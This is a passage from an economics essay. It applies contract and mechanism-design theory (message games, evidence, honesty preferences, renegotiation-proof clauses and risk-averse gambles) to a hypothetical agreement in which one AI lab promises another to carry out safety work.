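One way is to make something in the future depend on the promised work. The indemnity does so for a model in use. For a model that will soon retire, the contract could require Lab B to deposit a copy of the model and a sealed file of the test results by a fixed date. If Lab A later challenges the results, Lab B must either pay 10 in cash or promise to pay 100 if an outside evaluator reruns the test and gets materially different results. Suppose the rerun has a 2% chance of differing materially from real results and a 40% chance of differing materially from invented ones. The promise then costs an honest lab 2 on average and a dishonest lab 40, so only the dishonest lab chooses to pay the 10 in cash.

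If the labs behave as the theory predicts, Lab A never challenges honest results and nobody has to rerun the test. The arrangement then acts as an inspection that the labs rarely have to pay for. It assumes that the test gives similar results each time and that Lab B cannot guess them. If most models pass, a lab that skipped the test could write "passed" and would usually be right, so the file should contain detailed scores. Lab B must also trust someone to keep a copy of its model, which a company might refuse to do. Lab B must accept these terms before it decides whether to run the test, because a lab that had already skipped it would have no reason to agree.

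Tirole considers another way that a wrong decision could hurt the arbitrator later. In practice, courts and company headquarters reward people for past services that no longer affect anyone's payoffs. He suggests that they want a reputation for fairness, which gives the arbitrator a reason to decide correctly. He is uneasy with this explanation because a complete analysis would have to include everyone the arbitrator might deal with later. Concern for reputation would also do little for the two labs unless the truth was likely to come out. If the arbitrator cannot tell whether Lab B ran the test, and nobody will ever prove the decision wrong, deciding incorrectly would not damage the arbitrator's reputation.

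### Evidence that is costly to fake

The labs could also use evidence that is available, or easy to produce, in only one of the states. *Implementation with evidence* (Kartik and Tercieux, 2012) studies games in which the parties may choose to submit evidence. This includes hard evidence, which only some states make possible, and evidence that is merely harder to produce in some states than in others. Such games can enforce rules that fail Maskin monotonicity. Every enforceable rule must still meet a weaker version of monotonicity that takes evidence into account, and in economic environments any rule that meets it is enforceable. However, an earlier version of the paper proved this last result only for three or more parties, so two labs should check that it applies to them.

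Hard evidence may make the message game unnecessary. If only a lab that ran the test can produce a certain document, an ordinary clause can require Lab B to produce it or pay 15. A game becomes useful when a guilty lab could forge the evidence at some cost. Suppose handing over a real working record, including failed attempts and internal messages, costs Lab B 1, while a convincing forgery costs 25. In the test, Lab B could choose between paying 10 in cash and handing over the record. An honest lab would hand over the record at a cost of 1, and a dishonest lab would pay 10 rather than spend 25 on a forgery. This would work for a retired model, because forging the record costs the same whether or not anyone still uses the model.

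Kartik and colleagues report a strong result of this kind by Ben-Porath and Lipman. If, for any two states, some party has hard evidence that distinguishes them, a designer who can threaten large fines can enforce any rule through a game in which the players take turns. The result still holds if parties can forge evidence at a small cost.

This approach assumes that a convincing forgery would be harder to produce than the real record, which is doubtful for safety work. The labs' difficulty began because a careful team and a careless one could have written the same test reports. Depositing records every week would make them harder to forge after a dispute began, but a lab that planned its breach could forge them each week. The approach is therefore more plausible for work that produces many detailed records than for a promise to think carefully about a risk.

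### A small taste for honesty

If neither a future cost nor good evidence is available, the labs may still be able to rely on someone's preference for telling the truth when they have nothing to gain by lying. Kartik and colleagues show that even a tiny preference can be enough. Their mechanism is simpler than the clause with challenges. Lab A and Lab B each state "kept" or "broken". If Lab B states "broken", it pays Lab A 15. If the two statements differ, Lab B also pays an outsider a fine of 30.

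| Lab B's statement | If Lab A's statement agrees | If Lab A's statement differs |
|---|---|---|
| "Kept" | 0 | −30 |
| "Broken" | −15 | −45 |

The table shows Lab B's payoffs. Lab A receives 15 if Lab B states "broken" and nothing if Lab B states "kept", whatever Lab A itself states. Lab A therefore needs only a slight preference for honesty to tell the truth. Lying is then a strictly dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy is better whatever the other player does. Once Lab B has ruled out a lie by Lab A, it does best by telling the truth as well. After a breach, admitting it costs Lab B 15 and denying it costs 30. If Lab B kept its promise, stating "kept" costs nothing and stating "broken" costs 45. Since keeping the promise costs Lab B only 8, less than the 15 for an admitted breach, it keeps the promise.

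This reasoning takes two rounds, the first to remove Lab A's lie and the second to remove Lab B's. Lab B has to believe that Lab A will avoid a strictly dominated strategy, but the labs do not need the long chain of beliefs about each other's beliefs that common knowledge involves. Kartik and colleagues add that a little doubt about the state does not introduce bad outcomes here, though it can in the three-stage mechanism. An earlier version, *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty* (Holden, Kartik and Tercieux, 2012), extended the result to some settings in which the parties have different information.

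The mechanism requires what Kartik and colleagues call separable punishment. For each outcome the rule prescribes, there must be an alternative that the honest party likes just as much in every state and that the other party always likes less than the right outcome. Large enough fines satisfy this if the honest party is indifferent to them. Here the fine must exceed 15, or Lab B would not admit a breach.

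There is good evidence that many individuals have the required taste for honesty. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (Brown, Park and Velez, 2026) reports an experiment with 159 participants. Pairs of "workers" reported whether they were beginners or experts, and a third participant earned more when the workers' reports were true. If two beginners posed as experts, each earned $4 instead of $2, and the third participant earned $1 instead of $5. To claim expertise, some workers had to type "I am an expert", while others typed a neutral label such as "Option B". Workers told the truth more often when a false report was an explicit lie. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of ninety papers with about forty thousand subjects, who on average gave up roughly three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

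These were people playing for a few dollars, and a company has no conscience. The drafters could rely on a person's conscience by requiring a named engineer at Lab A to sign a plain sentence, such as "Lab B did not run the test", rather than having the company tick a box. But Lab A would probably choose the engineer and might make its wishes clear to them. Kartik and colleagues also note that people may care less about honesty when reporting on others than on themselves, and the engineer would be reporting on Lab B.

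Competition between the labs is a more serious obstacle, because it makes Lab A care whether Lab B pays the fine. If Lab A values each dollar that Lab B loses at one cent, a $30 million fine on Lab B is worth $300,000 to Lab A. Lab A could then gain by contradicting whatever it expects Lab B to state. Only an engineer who cared more about the truth than about that gain would sign an honest statement.

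## Covering breaches that nobody could describe in advance

Suppose Lab B finishes every safeguard it promised and deploys its next model. It then trains a smaller model to imitate that one, leaves out the safeguards, and supplies the copy to a partner company, which offers it to the public. The agreement with Lab A covers only models that Lab B deploys itself. Both labs know that Lab B has defeated the agreement's purpose while complying with its text.

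The labs had not thought of copies when they signed. They could have added a general promise not to defeat the purpose of the agreement, but a judge who cannot assess safeguard work would struggle to apply it. Maskin and Tirole showed, in what economists call the irrelevance theorem, that a message game can in principle cover unforeseen events.

### What the theorem covers

Maskin explains the theorem informally by saying that if the parties can assign probabilities to their possible future payoffs, they don't need to be able to describe the physical states that will produce them. Some contract will leave them as well off as one that described every state. The parties care about the states only because of the payoffs, so they can write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details once they know them.

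Maskin and Tirole compare this to a result Kenneth Arrow published in 1953. Instead of trading every good for every possible future, people can trade securities that pay money in different futures, buy the goods later, and end up equally well off.

The theorem does not make every contract complete. Maskin stresses that some facts may remain unverifiable, so the parties may have to settle for less than the ideal. They would face the same loss if they could describe everything in advance. For example, no message game could reveal that Lab B skipped the test on its retired model, even though the contract named the test. Omitting the test from the contract would not change this. The theorem therefore applies only to welfare-neutral contracts.

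### Contracting on numbers

Once the copy is on the market, Lab B has three options. The figures are again invented and in millions of dollars. Lab A loses if the copy stays as it is, because an accident would drive customers away from every developer.

| Number | Action, as it turns out | Lab B's payoff | Lab A's payoff | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leave the copy as it is | 20 | −30 | −10 |
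| 2 | Add the safeguards | 12 | −2 | 10 |
| 3 | Withdraw the copy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When they signed, the labs could not have filled in the column of actions, except for the last entry, "stop whatever is in dispute". But they could have written down the numbers and payoffs as one possibility among many. A number-based contract is a rule that picks a number and a set of payments for each such possibility. The labs' rule might be to carry out the action with the highest joint payoff, and to have Lab B compensate Lab A for any loss and pay it 30% of the joint payoff. Here the rule picks number 2. Lab B pays Lab A 2 in compensation and 3 as its share of the joint payoff, so Lab B keeps 7 and Lab A gains 3.

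Maskin and Tirole call the missing column the deciphering key, because it matches each number to a physical action. The contract cannot refer to any physical property of the actions. It can include the rule "carry out the action that Lab B named", but not "carry out the safer action", because the labs cannot define "safer" for actions they have not imagined.

The contract therefore serves the purpose of the agreement only as far as the labs' own payoffs reflect that purpose. If the unsafeguarded copy cost Lab A only 5, leaving it on the market would have a joint payoff of 15, and the rule would allow that however dangerous the copy was to the public. To protect outsiders, the labs must first make themselves pay for harm to outsiders, as the indemnity does.

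### Naming the actions and challenging them

The court knows neither the payoffs nor the key, so the labs have to supply both. Maskin and Tirole first show how this works when fines can be as large as needed. They assume that money adds to each party's payoff without changing how much that party values the actions. They also assume that one describable action, here withdrawal, is always available. The contract must be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative would make one party better off without making the other worse off.

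Lab B announces the list of feasible actions, both labs' payoffs and the key. If it refuses, it pays a large fine and withdraws the copy. If Lab A accepts the announcement, the labs apply the number-based contract to Lab B's figures. If Lab A challenges it, Lab B pays Lab A a fine (30 in this example), and Lab A chooses what to dispute.

Lab A can dispute the list of actions. Suppose a stronger set of safeguards would be worth 10 to Lab B and 1 to Lab A. The joint payoff of 11 would be the highest available, so the rule would select these safeguards, and Lab B would pay 3.3 and keep 6.7. Lab B would rather keep 7, so it leaves them off its list. Lab A then only has to show the court that the stronger safeguards are feasible. It could also point out a listed action that is not feasible. In either case, Lab B withdraws the copy and loses its fine.

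The second kind of challenge disputes what Lab B says about its own payoffs. Suppose Lab B says that adding the ordinary safeguards is worth only 4 to it. The joint payoff would appear to be 2, and Lab B would pay 2.6 instead of 5. Lab A offers Lab B a choice between adding the safeguards, with no further payment, and withdrawing the copy in return for 8 in cash. Lab B would take the cash if it valued the safeguarded copy at 4, but it actually values it at 12, so it adds the safeguards and the challenge succeeds. If the challenge had failed, Lab A would have owed an outsider 60.

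This test also catches a false key. Lab B might swap the labels, so that number 2 appears to mean leaving the copy alone. It would then pay 5, keep 15 and leave Lab A with a loss of 25. But the swap implies that adding the safeguards is worth 20 to Lab B. Lab A can instead offer Lab B 16 in cash to withdraw the copy. A lab that stood to gain 20 would refuse, but Lab B accepts because the safeguarded copy is worth only 12 to it. After the fine, Lab B has lost 14 and Lab A has gained 14.

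Lab A can also dispute what Lab B says about Lab A's payoffs. If Lab B states that the safeguarded copy causes Lab A no loss, Lab B pays 3.6 instead of 5. Lab A responds by stating its true loss of 2. Lab A has to give the fine it received to an outsider, since otherwise it could collect 30 just by restating its figures. If Lab B accepts the correction, the labs apply the contract to the corrected figures.

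Lab A might exaggerate its loss, so Lab B may challenge the correction. Lab A then pays Lab B 30 and takes a test of its own. If Lab A, which is losing 2, had claimed a loss of 8, Lab B could make it choose between leaving the safeguarded copy on sale and paying 5 to have it withdrawn. A lab that was losing 8 would pay, but Lab A would leave the copy on sale, which would show that it had lied.

Lab B therefore cannot lie about its own payoffs, or understate Lab A's losses, without paying a fine. It could overstate Lab A's losses without Lab A objecting, but it would only be giving money away. Because the contract is Pareto-optimal, Lab B can get more than its share only at Lab A's expense, and Lab A would then challenge.

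### The general proof

Theorem 1 drops the large fines and the assumption that money and actions contribute separately to payoffs. The fallback must still be available in every state, both parties must like it less than what the contract prescribes, and the contract must leave room to make either party pay a little more. Under these conditions, a message game can implement any Pareto-optimal, welfare-neutral contract in subgame-perfect equilibrium, even if nobody can describe the states beforehand. For the two labs, the game would run as follows:

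1. Lab B proposes a list of feasible actions and a second message game for choosing among them.
2. Lab A accepts the proposal or challenges it. It can produce a feasible action that Lab B omitted, identify an infeasible one that Lab B included, or demonstrate that the second game could end with the wrong payoffs.
3. If the challenge succeeds, Lab A chooses whatever action and payments it likes best. If it fails, the labs carry out the fallback and both pay a penalty.
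4. If Lab A accepts, the labs play the second game.

To show that the second game is faulty, Lab A has to present one possible set of payoffs, a key, and an equilibrium of the game that does not give the labs what the contract prescribes for those payoffs. It does not have to prove what the real payoffs are. The argument is mathematical, so the court could ask an expert to check it.

If Lab B makes a correct proposal, any challenge would fail and lead to the fallback, so Lab A accepts and the second game produces the right payoffs. If Lab B makes a false proposal, Lab A can challenge it and take its favourite outcome, which gives Lab A more than the contract would have. Because the contract was Pareto-optimal, Lab B then gets less than it would have under the contract, so it makes a correct proposal.

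The remaining step is to prove that a correct second game always exists. Once the list of actions is settled, the labs are in the situation that Moore and Repullo studied, so Maskin and Tirole check that Moore and Repullo's conditions hold. The main condition is a preference reversal. It holds for any two states that are not equivalent, because some party ranks a particular gamble and another outcome in opposite orders in the two states.

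The drafters can offer that gamble and that outcome as the two options in the test. They also need to stop the parties from starting a test because they would like its results. Maskin and Tirole do this by making each option very likely to be replaced by the fallback, for example nine times in ten. The challenged party still prefers the same option, but the challenger now expects to do worse under the test than under the contract.

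### Offering a single action

Listing every feasible action could take enormous work, especially in software, where a developer could change a model in countless ways. Maskin and Tirole therefore add a simpler first step. Lab B proposes one action and one payment. If Lab A accepts, they carry out the proposal and the game ends. If Lab A rejects it, Lab A pays an outsider a small fee and the labs play the full game.

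With a fee of 0.1, Lab A could get 2.9 by rejecting the proposal, since the full game would give it 3 before the fee. Lab B can therefore offer to add the safeguards and pay 4.9, which also leaves Lab A with 2.9. Lab A would reject a lower payment. As the fee shrinks, the result approaches what the contract prescribes. An outsider would see only a settlement offer and an acceptance.

This opening still requires the labs to be able to list every action if they disagree. Maskin and Tirole give another version for cases where that is impossible. Lab B announces the payoffs and names only the action it proposes, with its number. For a small fee, Lab A can then ask which action has some other number, or which number belongs to an action it has thought of. It can challenge the answer as before. This version needs a slightly stronger condition than welfare neutrality. The contract must treat two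 states alike whenever the same combinations of payoffs are attainable in both.

### What the labs and the court must know

When they sign, the parties must know the probabilities of their future payoffs and how their own decisions will affect those probabilities. Later, they must both learn the state, including each other's payoffs. The court needs to know much less, but it must be able to tell afterwards whether an action was feasible.

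That may be difficult for a court judging AI developers. If Lab B left the stronger safeguards off its list, it could claim that the model is too small to run them. The court would then have to resolve the kind of technical dispute that the message game was meant to avoid. Lab A could prove otherwise by building a working copy of the model with those safeguards, but only if it had access to the model. Such an agreement should therefore give an outside engineer the right to try any action whose feasibility the labs dispute.

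Maskin and Tirole conjectured that their theorem would still hold if the parties acquired private information after signing. This turned out to be correct, provided the parties have the same information when they sign. If they have private information both when they sign and when they carry out the contract, being unable to describe the states can make them worse off. Lab B can therefore be the only one who later knows exactly what a copy is worth to it, but at signing it should not know more than Lab A about what it is likely to build.

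### Whether anyone can forecast the payoffs

Tirole defends the assumption about forecasting by pointing to the models that he and Maskin were criticising. In those models, contracts are incomplete because of transaction costs, such as the difficulty of foreseeing events and describing them. But the parties are also assumed to invest in whatever way maximises their expected payoffs, which they can do only if they already know how likely the various payoffs are. An event in such a model is therefore never truly unforeseen, even if it is impossible to describe.

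This exposes an inconsistency in the models even if no real company could forecast its payoffs, but the two labs would have to make those forecasts. Tirole himself doubts that the theorem describes real contracts and suggests that it is more of a challenge to economists' models. Maskin also conceded in 2002 that it "may well be too much to expect" people to make such forecasts. He thought that bounded rationality, the limits on people's ability to reason and foresee, might explain incomplete contracts better, but that nobody had yet developed a useful model of it. *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) had surveyed attempts to model events that people truly fail to foresee, and also found that hurdles remained before contract theory could use such models.

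Tirole's most damaging doubt is about how people could forecast the probabilities of payoffs when they cannot imagine the events behind them. He supposes that they reason by analogy, as someone starting a difficult research project might compare it to earlier ones. But two parties will have different experiences, and they may disagree about how far an analogy holds. Tirole concludes that they would usually have different information when they sign, and that negotiation would seldom remove the difference.

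Maskin and Tirole expect that parties who openly disagreed about the probabilities would choose a different contract, but would still lose nothing by being unable to describe the states. Private information at signing is a more serious problem, because the theorem is not guaranteed to hold if the parties also have private information later. AI developers could easily have both, since each knows its own unpublished research when it signs and its own commercial plans when a dispute begins.

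To estimate the contract's effect on the labs from the earlier figures, suppose both labs think there is a 10% chance that Lab B will find some way to gain 20 while making Lab A lose 30, and that they will not bargain about it afterwards. Without the number-based contract, Lab A expects to lose 3 and Lab B expects to gain 2. With it, Lab A expects to gain 0.3 and Lab B expects to gain 0.7. The contract therefore leaves Lab A 3.3 better off and Lab B 1.3 worse off, so both would agree to it if Lab A paid Lab B any amount between those two figures.

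Now suppose Lab B's engineers are already experimenting with unsafeguarded copies, so Lab B privately puts the chance at 60%. The contract would cost it 7.8, but Lab A would still pay no more than 3.3. Lab B would refuse to sign, although at the true odds the contract would be worth 19.8 to Lab A. Lab A might take the refusal as a warning and offer more, but then Lab B could also refuse when it had no such plans, just to get a higher price. The labs could have the same problem with an event they could describe, but then Lab A could at least ask whether Lab B was working on copies.

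### Events too complex to describe

People can also fail to describe an event whose odds and consequences they fully understand. *Undescribable Contingencies* (Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli, 2003) cites the American judge Potter Stewart, who doubted that he could ever define hard-core pornography but wrote, "I know it when I see it". Two AI developers might similarly doubt that they could define a reckless deployment, yet expect to recognize one.

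Al-Najjar and colleagues model a complete description of a state as an infinite list of features, each either present or absent. A contract can mention only a finite number of these features. The researchers then construct an event whose probability is, say, one half, and stays at one half however many features anyone has checked. Two people who want to insure each other against this event cannot write a contract that helps. Any finite list of conditions is as likely to hold when the event happens as when it does not, so the best they can do is agree on no payments.

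The result depends on an unusual kind of probability. The model has as many states as there are whole numbers, and each has probability zero, yet together they have probability one. Ordinary probability theory rules this out because it requires the probabilities of separate states to add up to the total. Al-Najjar and colleagues prove that any model of a wholly undescribable event needs such features. Using more conventional probabilities, Anderlini and Felli had earlier found that if payoffs change smoothly with the outcome, a long enough description comes as close as the parties like to the ideal contract. In practice, a longer definition of recklessness will probably cover more cases, although the labs may run out of time and patience before it covers most of them.

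Al-Najjar and colleagues call their work "orthogonal" to the debate about message games, so it should not be read as evidence against Maskin and Tirole. The people in their model know the consequences and probabilities of every event, which is the foresight that the irrelevance theorem requires, but they cannot tell a court in advance which states count. Al-Najjar and colleagues add that a suitable message game would be these parties' only hope of making the outcome depend on such an event. Their work therefore strengthens the case for a message game when the labs can recognise a reckless deployment but not define it. It does not help if the labs have no idea what might happen.

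### Pricing the copy without having thought of it

To cover the unsafeguarded copy, the labs had to foresee only that Lab B might find some profitable way around the text that would hurt Lab A, which is a fairly ordinary thing to expect of a competitor. They did not have to foresee copies. They also had less to forecast than the theorem suggests, because their rule is a formula that picks an action and a payment for any set of payoffs, including sets that neither lab considered. Poor forecasts could still make the contract a bad deal for one of them or make the fines too small. A fine chosen when the labs expected stakes of about 20 may not deter a lie if the stakes turn out to be 300.

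The indemnity from the original clause covers many of the same breaches more simply, because its cost depends on the risk of an incident and not on how Lab B created that risk. Suppose Lab B must state that it has neither broken its promises nor defeated their purpose, and the indemnity covers incidents caused by any model trained on the outputs of Lab B's models. If supplying a copy to a partner raises the risk of an incident as much as skipping the safeguards would, Lab B, if challenged, would again pay the cash and so admit the breach, even though the contract never mentioned supplying copies.

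The drafters would still have to describe the harms and the models that the indemnity covers. If it covered only models that Lab B deployed itself, the copy would not change what the indemnity cost Lab B, so Lab B would sign it and pass the test. A broad definition, such as any model that Lab B built, helped to build or earned money from, is safer. Harms are probably easier to list than breaches, since deaths, large financial losses and stolen data will matter whatever technique causes them. But the indemnity would not cover a breach that caused only unlisted harm, such as a gradual loss of public trust in AI developers.

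## Stopping the parties from bargaining the fines away

Every version of the clause so far sends money to an outsider when a challenge fails. In the original clause, the outsider is owed the 30 that Lab B paid into escrow and another 30 from Lab A. Neither lab gains from these payments, so before the money leaves escrow they could agree to cancel both fines and split the 60 between them.

Suppose the labs would split the 60 equally. Suppose also that the outsider already holds Lab B's signed indemnity, so the labs cannot cancel the indemnity as well.

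| After a challenge | Lab B, as written | Lab A, as written | Lab B, fines split | Lab A, fines split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab B kept its promise and signs | −32 | −30 | −2 | 0 |
| Lab B broke its promise and signs | −50 | −30 | −20 | 0 |
| Lab B pays cash | −40 | +30 | −40 | +30 |

After a breach, Lab B now loses 20 by signing the indemnity and 40 by paying cash, so it signs, and a valid challenge fails. Lab A gains nothing from a valid challenge and loses nothing from a false one, so if there are any legal fees, it will never challenge. Lab B can then skip the work, state "kept" and pay nothing. This happens even if the labs never renegotiate, because both can foresee that they would.

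Dividing the 60 differently does not help. If Lab B gets back more than 10, it signs after a breach. If it gets back 10 or less, Lab A gets at least 50 and its own fine is only 30, so it profits from challenging an innocent Lab B. According to Maskin, renegotiation generally makes it hard to punish one party without rewarding the other.

### How much a contract can still achieve

In *Implementation and Renegotiation*, Maskin and Moore (1999) work out which rules a contract can enforce when the parties can always renegotiate. They assume that both parties can predict how the bargaining will end, that it captures every joint gain, and that neither party accepts less than the contract already gives it.

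If the parties are also indifferent to risk, these assumptions turn any message game between two of them into a contest over a fixed sum. They bargain to the most valuable outcome whatever the game prescribes, so one party's gain is the other's loss. The contract can therefore no longer make both of them lose by disagreeing.

Maskin and Moore show how much this matters with an example of a buyer and a seller. In a version with small numbers, the seller can spend 6 on improving a good before selling it. The good is worth 20 to the buyer if improved and 10 if not, and nothing to the seller. The improvement is worthwhile because it adds 10 and costs 6. Both parties know whether the seller made it, but a court does not.

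Suppose a contract tries to make the seller improve the good by setting a price of 19 and letting the buyer refuse the good. The buyer can refuse even an improved good and then bargain for it, and if they split its value equally, the price is 10. An unimproved good would sell for 5 after the same refusal. Improving the good therefore raises the price by only 5, so the seller doesn't spend the 6 that the improvement would cost.

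A better-designed contract cannot raise the difference above 5. Suppose each party reports whether the seller improved the good, and the seller reports "improved" while the buyer reports "not improved". The court cannot tell who is lying, so the contract must prescribe the same outcome whichever party is lying.

- If the seller did improve the good, the buyer must not gain by lying. The price for an improved good therefore cannot exceed what the buyer would end up paying after the disagreement.
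- If the seller did not improve it, the seller must not gain by lying. The price for an unimproved good therefore cannot be lower than what the seller would end up receiving after the disagreement.

The gap between the two honest prices is therefore no larger than the gap between what the buyer would pay for an improved good and for an unimproved one after a disagreement. If the contract responds to a disagreement by ordering a sale at a fixed price, the buyer pays the same for either good and there is no gap. If it orders no sale, the parties bargain and the buyer pays 10 for an improved good or 5 for an unimproved one, plus any fixed sum the contract adds, so the gap is 5. A lottery between these two responses produces a gap between zero and 5. The seller can therefore never recover more than half the benefit it creates for the buyer.

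The seller in this example pays for something that benefits only the buyer. In *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting* (1999), Yeon-Koo Che and Donald Hausch found that a contract may be no better than none if the parties cannot rule out renegotiation and their investments are sufficiently cooperative, meaning that they mainly benefit the other party. Safeguard work fits this description quite well, since Lab B bears the cost and much of the benefit goes to others.

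The labs would face a similar ceiling if they could cancel the indemnity too. Signing it costs Lab B an average of 20 after a breach and 2 otherwise. If the labs cancelled it and split the saving equally, Lab B would in effect pay Lab A 10 after a breach and 1 otherwise. A contract could then make breaking the promise at most 9 more expensive than keeping it, just above the 8 that Lab B saves by skipping the work. A larger indemnity would raise the ceiling in proportion, so the labs are better placed than the buyer and seller, who cannot change what the good is worth.

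### When there are too many things to name

Renegotiation does more damage when the parties cannot describe in advance what they will want. Suppose a buyer will need one of many possible designs, but neither party knows yet which one. The right design will be worth 100 to the buyer and cost the seller 20. The contract sets a price of 60 and lets the buyer name the design later.

The buyer could name a lavish design that is also worth 100 but costs the seller 90. The buyer would gain 40 and the seller would lose 30. Switching to the right design saves 70, and if the parties share this equally, the buyer ends up with 75 and the seller with 5. If the buyer had named the right design at once, each would have gained 40. Letting the seller choose is no better, because it could name a worthless design that costs nothing to make. The parties would then switch to the right one on terms that leave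 the seller with 100 and the buyer with a loss of 20.

If there are only a few possible designs, the contract can exclude the bad ones. Ilya Segal's *Complexity and Renegotiation* (1999) and Hart and Moore's paper of the same year study what happens as the number of possibilities grows. As Maskin describes their models, once there are enough possible states, even the best message game leaves the parties no better off than they would be with no contract.

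Renegotiation also affects contracts for breaches that nobody foresaw. The number-based contract for the unsafeguarded copy relied on a lab naming an action that nobody could describe at signing, and on a fallback that both labs disliked. If the labs can renegotiate to avoid the fallback, it no longer deters a false list. Under some conditions, it does not matter that the parties cannot describe the states in advance. Maskin and Tirole prove that these conditions are harder to meet when the parties can renegotiate. They say this is because the contract can no longer use an outcome bad for both parties as a threat.

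These negative results depend on the three assumptions that Hart was uneasy about: indifference to risk, no third party and complete freedom to renegotiate. The labs could try to make each assumption false.

### Registering the contract and hiring an arbitrator

Maskin and Tirole ask why rational parties could not declare their contract irrevocable, as people do when they set up an irrevocable trust. The usual answer is that a court acts only when someone sues, so nobody will stop two parties who both want to cancel their agreement. They reply that the parties could register the contract publicly and play the message game in front of an arbitrator. They point out that the legal system already accommodates similar arrangements in labour negotiations.

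In the labs' case, the arbitrator would hold the deposits and pay the outsider as soon as Lab B signed the indemnity, leaving the labs nothing to split. If Lab B were in breach, it would again lose 50 by signing and 40 by paying cash, so valid challenges would succeed.

The labs might still settle after a challenge but before Lab B chooses. If the challenge is false, both know that Lab B is about to sign, which would cost Lab B 32 and Lab A 30. Dropping the challenge saves them 62 in total. If they split this equally, Lab A gains 1 overall, so its fine no longer deters it from making a false challenge. The drafters can fix this by raising Lab A's fine to 60. Dropping the challenge then saves 92, and Lab A still loses 14 after receiving its half. The larger fine doesn't give a guilty Lab B a reason to sign, because the money goes to the outsider before either lab can take any of it.

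Maskin and Moore find that a third party can also solve the buyer and seller's problem. In the small example, the seller states whether it improved the good. If it says "not improved", the price is 10. If it says "improved", the buyer can agree and pay 20, or challenge the statement. A challenge cancels the sale and makes the buyer pay 12.5 to an outsider. The buyer and seller may then bargain over the good.

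| Buyer's payoff if the seller says "improved" | Agree and pay 20 | Challenge, then bargain |
|---|---|---|
| The good is improved | 0 | 10 − 12.5 = −2.5 |
| The good is not improved | −10 | 5 − 12.5 = −7.5 |

The buyer agrees with the seller's statement if it is true and challenges it if it is false. A seller who lies gets 5 from the later bargaining instead of the 10 it would get by telling the truth. The seller therefore tells the truth and earns 10 more for an improved good, so it spends the 6 to improve it. The outsider does not need to know anything about the good.

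However, the outsider has an interest in how the game ends. After a valid challenge under the labs' clause, it receives 10 if Lab B pays cash. If Lab B signs, it receives 90 in fines, counting Lab A's larger fine, and an indemnity worth 20. Signing costs Lab B only 10 more than paying cash. If the outsider secretly promised to refund Lab B an amount between 10 and 100, both would gain, and Lab A's valid challenge would fail. Maskin and Moore acknowledge the risk of such collusion and say that economists disagree about whether a contract can rule it out. A fund that depends on donations would be a poor recipient. A national treasury would be safer, as would a charity that the arbitrator draws by lot after Lab B has chosen.

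### Rewarding whoever reports a side deal

An arbitrator can refuse to change the original contract, but the labs might write a second one that undoes it. For example, each could promise to compensate the other for any fine. Maskin and Tirole suggest a clause that gives each lab a reason to reveal such a deal. If one lab produces evidence of a second contract, that contract is void and the other lab owes the first lab a large penalty.

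Suppose the penalty is 100 and the labs have a secret agreement that would give each 30. The figures below show each lab's gain compared with having no secret agreement.

| | Lab B stays silent | Lab B reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A stays silent | 30, 30 | −100, 100 |
| Lab A reports it | 100, −100 | 0, 0 |

Each lab does better by reporting an agreement to waive the fines, whatever the other lab does, so neither should sign one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's self-interest defeats an arrangement that would benefit both. Here the dilemma helps the drafters, who want the fines to stand.

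Hart pointed out to Maskin and Tirole that the parties could get around this clause by each signing a separate contract with a middleman, so that neither has a second contract with the other. For instance, a cloud company that supplies both labs could give each of them a discount after a failed challenge. Maskin and Tirole answer that the penalty can also cover any set of third-party contracts that has the same effect as a second contract between the parties. They add that the original contract could ban all later dealings with third parties, but only once someone has departed from the expected play, so the ban would rarely take effect.

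Two AI developers could hardly operate under such a ban, since each depends on suppliers, customers and investors. A penalty for equivalent contracts is more practical, but an arbitrator would have to decide whether a discount was really compensation for a fine, which could be as hard to establish as the original breach. The clause also does little to prevent an informal understanding, such as a promise to be lenient with each other next year, because there would be no document to use as evidence. The developers could not enforce such a promise in court, but they might trust it anyway if they expect to deal with each other for years.

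Economists have not settled whether parties can commit not to renegotiate. Maskin and Moore note in their joint paper that they disagree about this. Maskin believes that fully rational parties ought to be able to, while Moore argued the opposite in work with Hart. Maskin and Tirole concede that renegotiation is widespread in practice, although they think economists lack a theory of why rational parties would allow it.

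### Replacing the fine with a gamble

Maskin also offers a solution that lets the parties renegotiate but assumes they are risk-averse, meaning that each would pay to avoid an even chance of winning or losing the same amount.

In this version, Lab A keeps the 30 that Lab B pays when challenged. If the challenge fails, a machine immediately tosses a fair coin, and Lab A either pays Lab B a large sum, g, or receives g from Lab B. Lab B gains nothing on average from the gamble, so if it doesn't mind risk, it has no new reason to make a valid challenge fail, and after a breach it still pays 10 in cash to avoid an indemnity that costs it 20. Lab A does mind risk, so the drafters can make g large enough for the gamble to hurt Lab A as much as a certain loss of 60.

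To calculate g, the drafters need a measure of Lab A's dislike of risk. A common assumption is that a party finds losing half its wealth as bad as doubling its wealth would be good. If Lab A is worth W, it then regards the gamble as equivalent to having

√((W + g)(W − g))

for certain. Suppose Lab A is worth $10 billion, or 10,000 in the units used here. If g is 1,094, this formula gives 9,940, so the gamble is as bad as losing 60. A false challenge brings Lab A 30 from Lab B and a gamble equivalent to losing 60, so it leaves Lab A worse off by 30.

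The labs might renegotiate before the coin toss, but they have no reason to afterward, because one then owes the other money and any change would hurt one of them. If the challenge is false, both expect the gamble, and Lab A would pay up to 60 to cancel it. Lab B would accept any payment, so if they split the gain equally, Lab A pays 30. It has already collected 30, so it breaks even. To deter Lab A, the drafters must make the gamble twice as bad for it, equivalent to losing 120, which requires a g of about 1,545. Lab A then pays 60 to cancel the gamble and loses 30 overall.

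If the challenge is valid, Lab B will pay the cash, so the coin toss will not happen. Maskin argues that Lab A would veto any proposal to cancel the gamble, because cancelling it might give Lab B a reason to make the challenge fail.

Maskin and Tirole formalize this idea in their Theorem 3. If both parties are at least slightly risk-averse and can pay each other any amount, a message game can enforce any Pareto-optimal contract that meets a slightly stronger version of welfare neutrality. This holds even if the parties can renegotiate and could not describe the states in advance. The stronger condition requires the contract to treat two states alike if they offer the same gains from renegotiation.

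### Whether a large company would fear the gamble

The theorem needs only slight risk aversion because it allows unlimited payments, but real companies could not ignore their size. The table uses the same assumption about risk and shows the gamble that would be as bad for Lab A as losing $120 million.

| Lab A's worth | Amount it would win or lose on the coin toss | Share of its worth |
|---|---|---|
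| $1 billion | $475 million | 47% |
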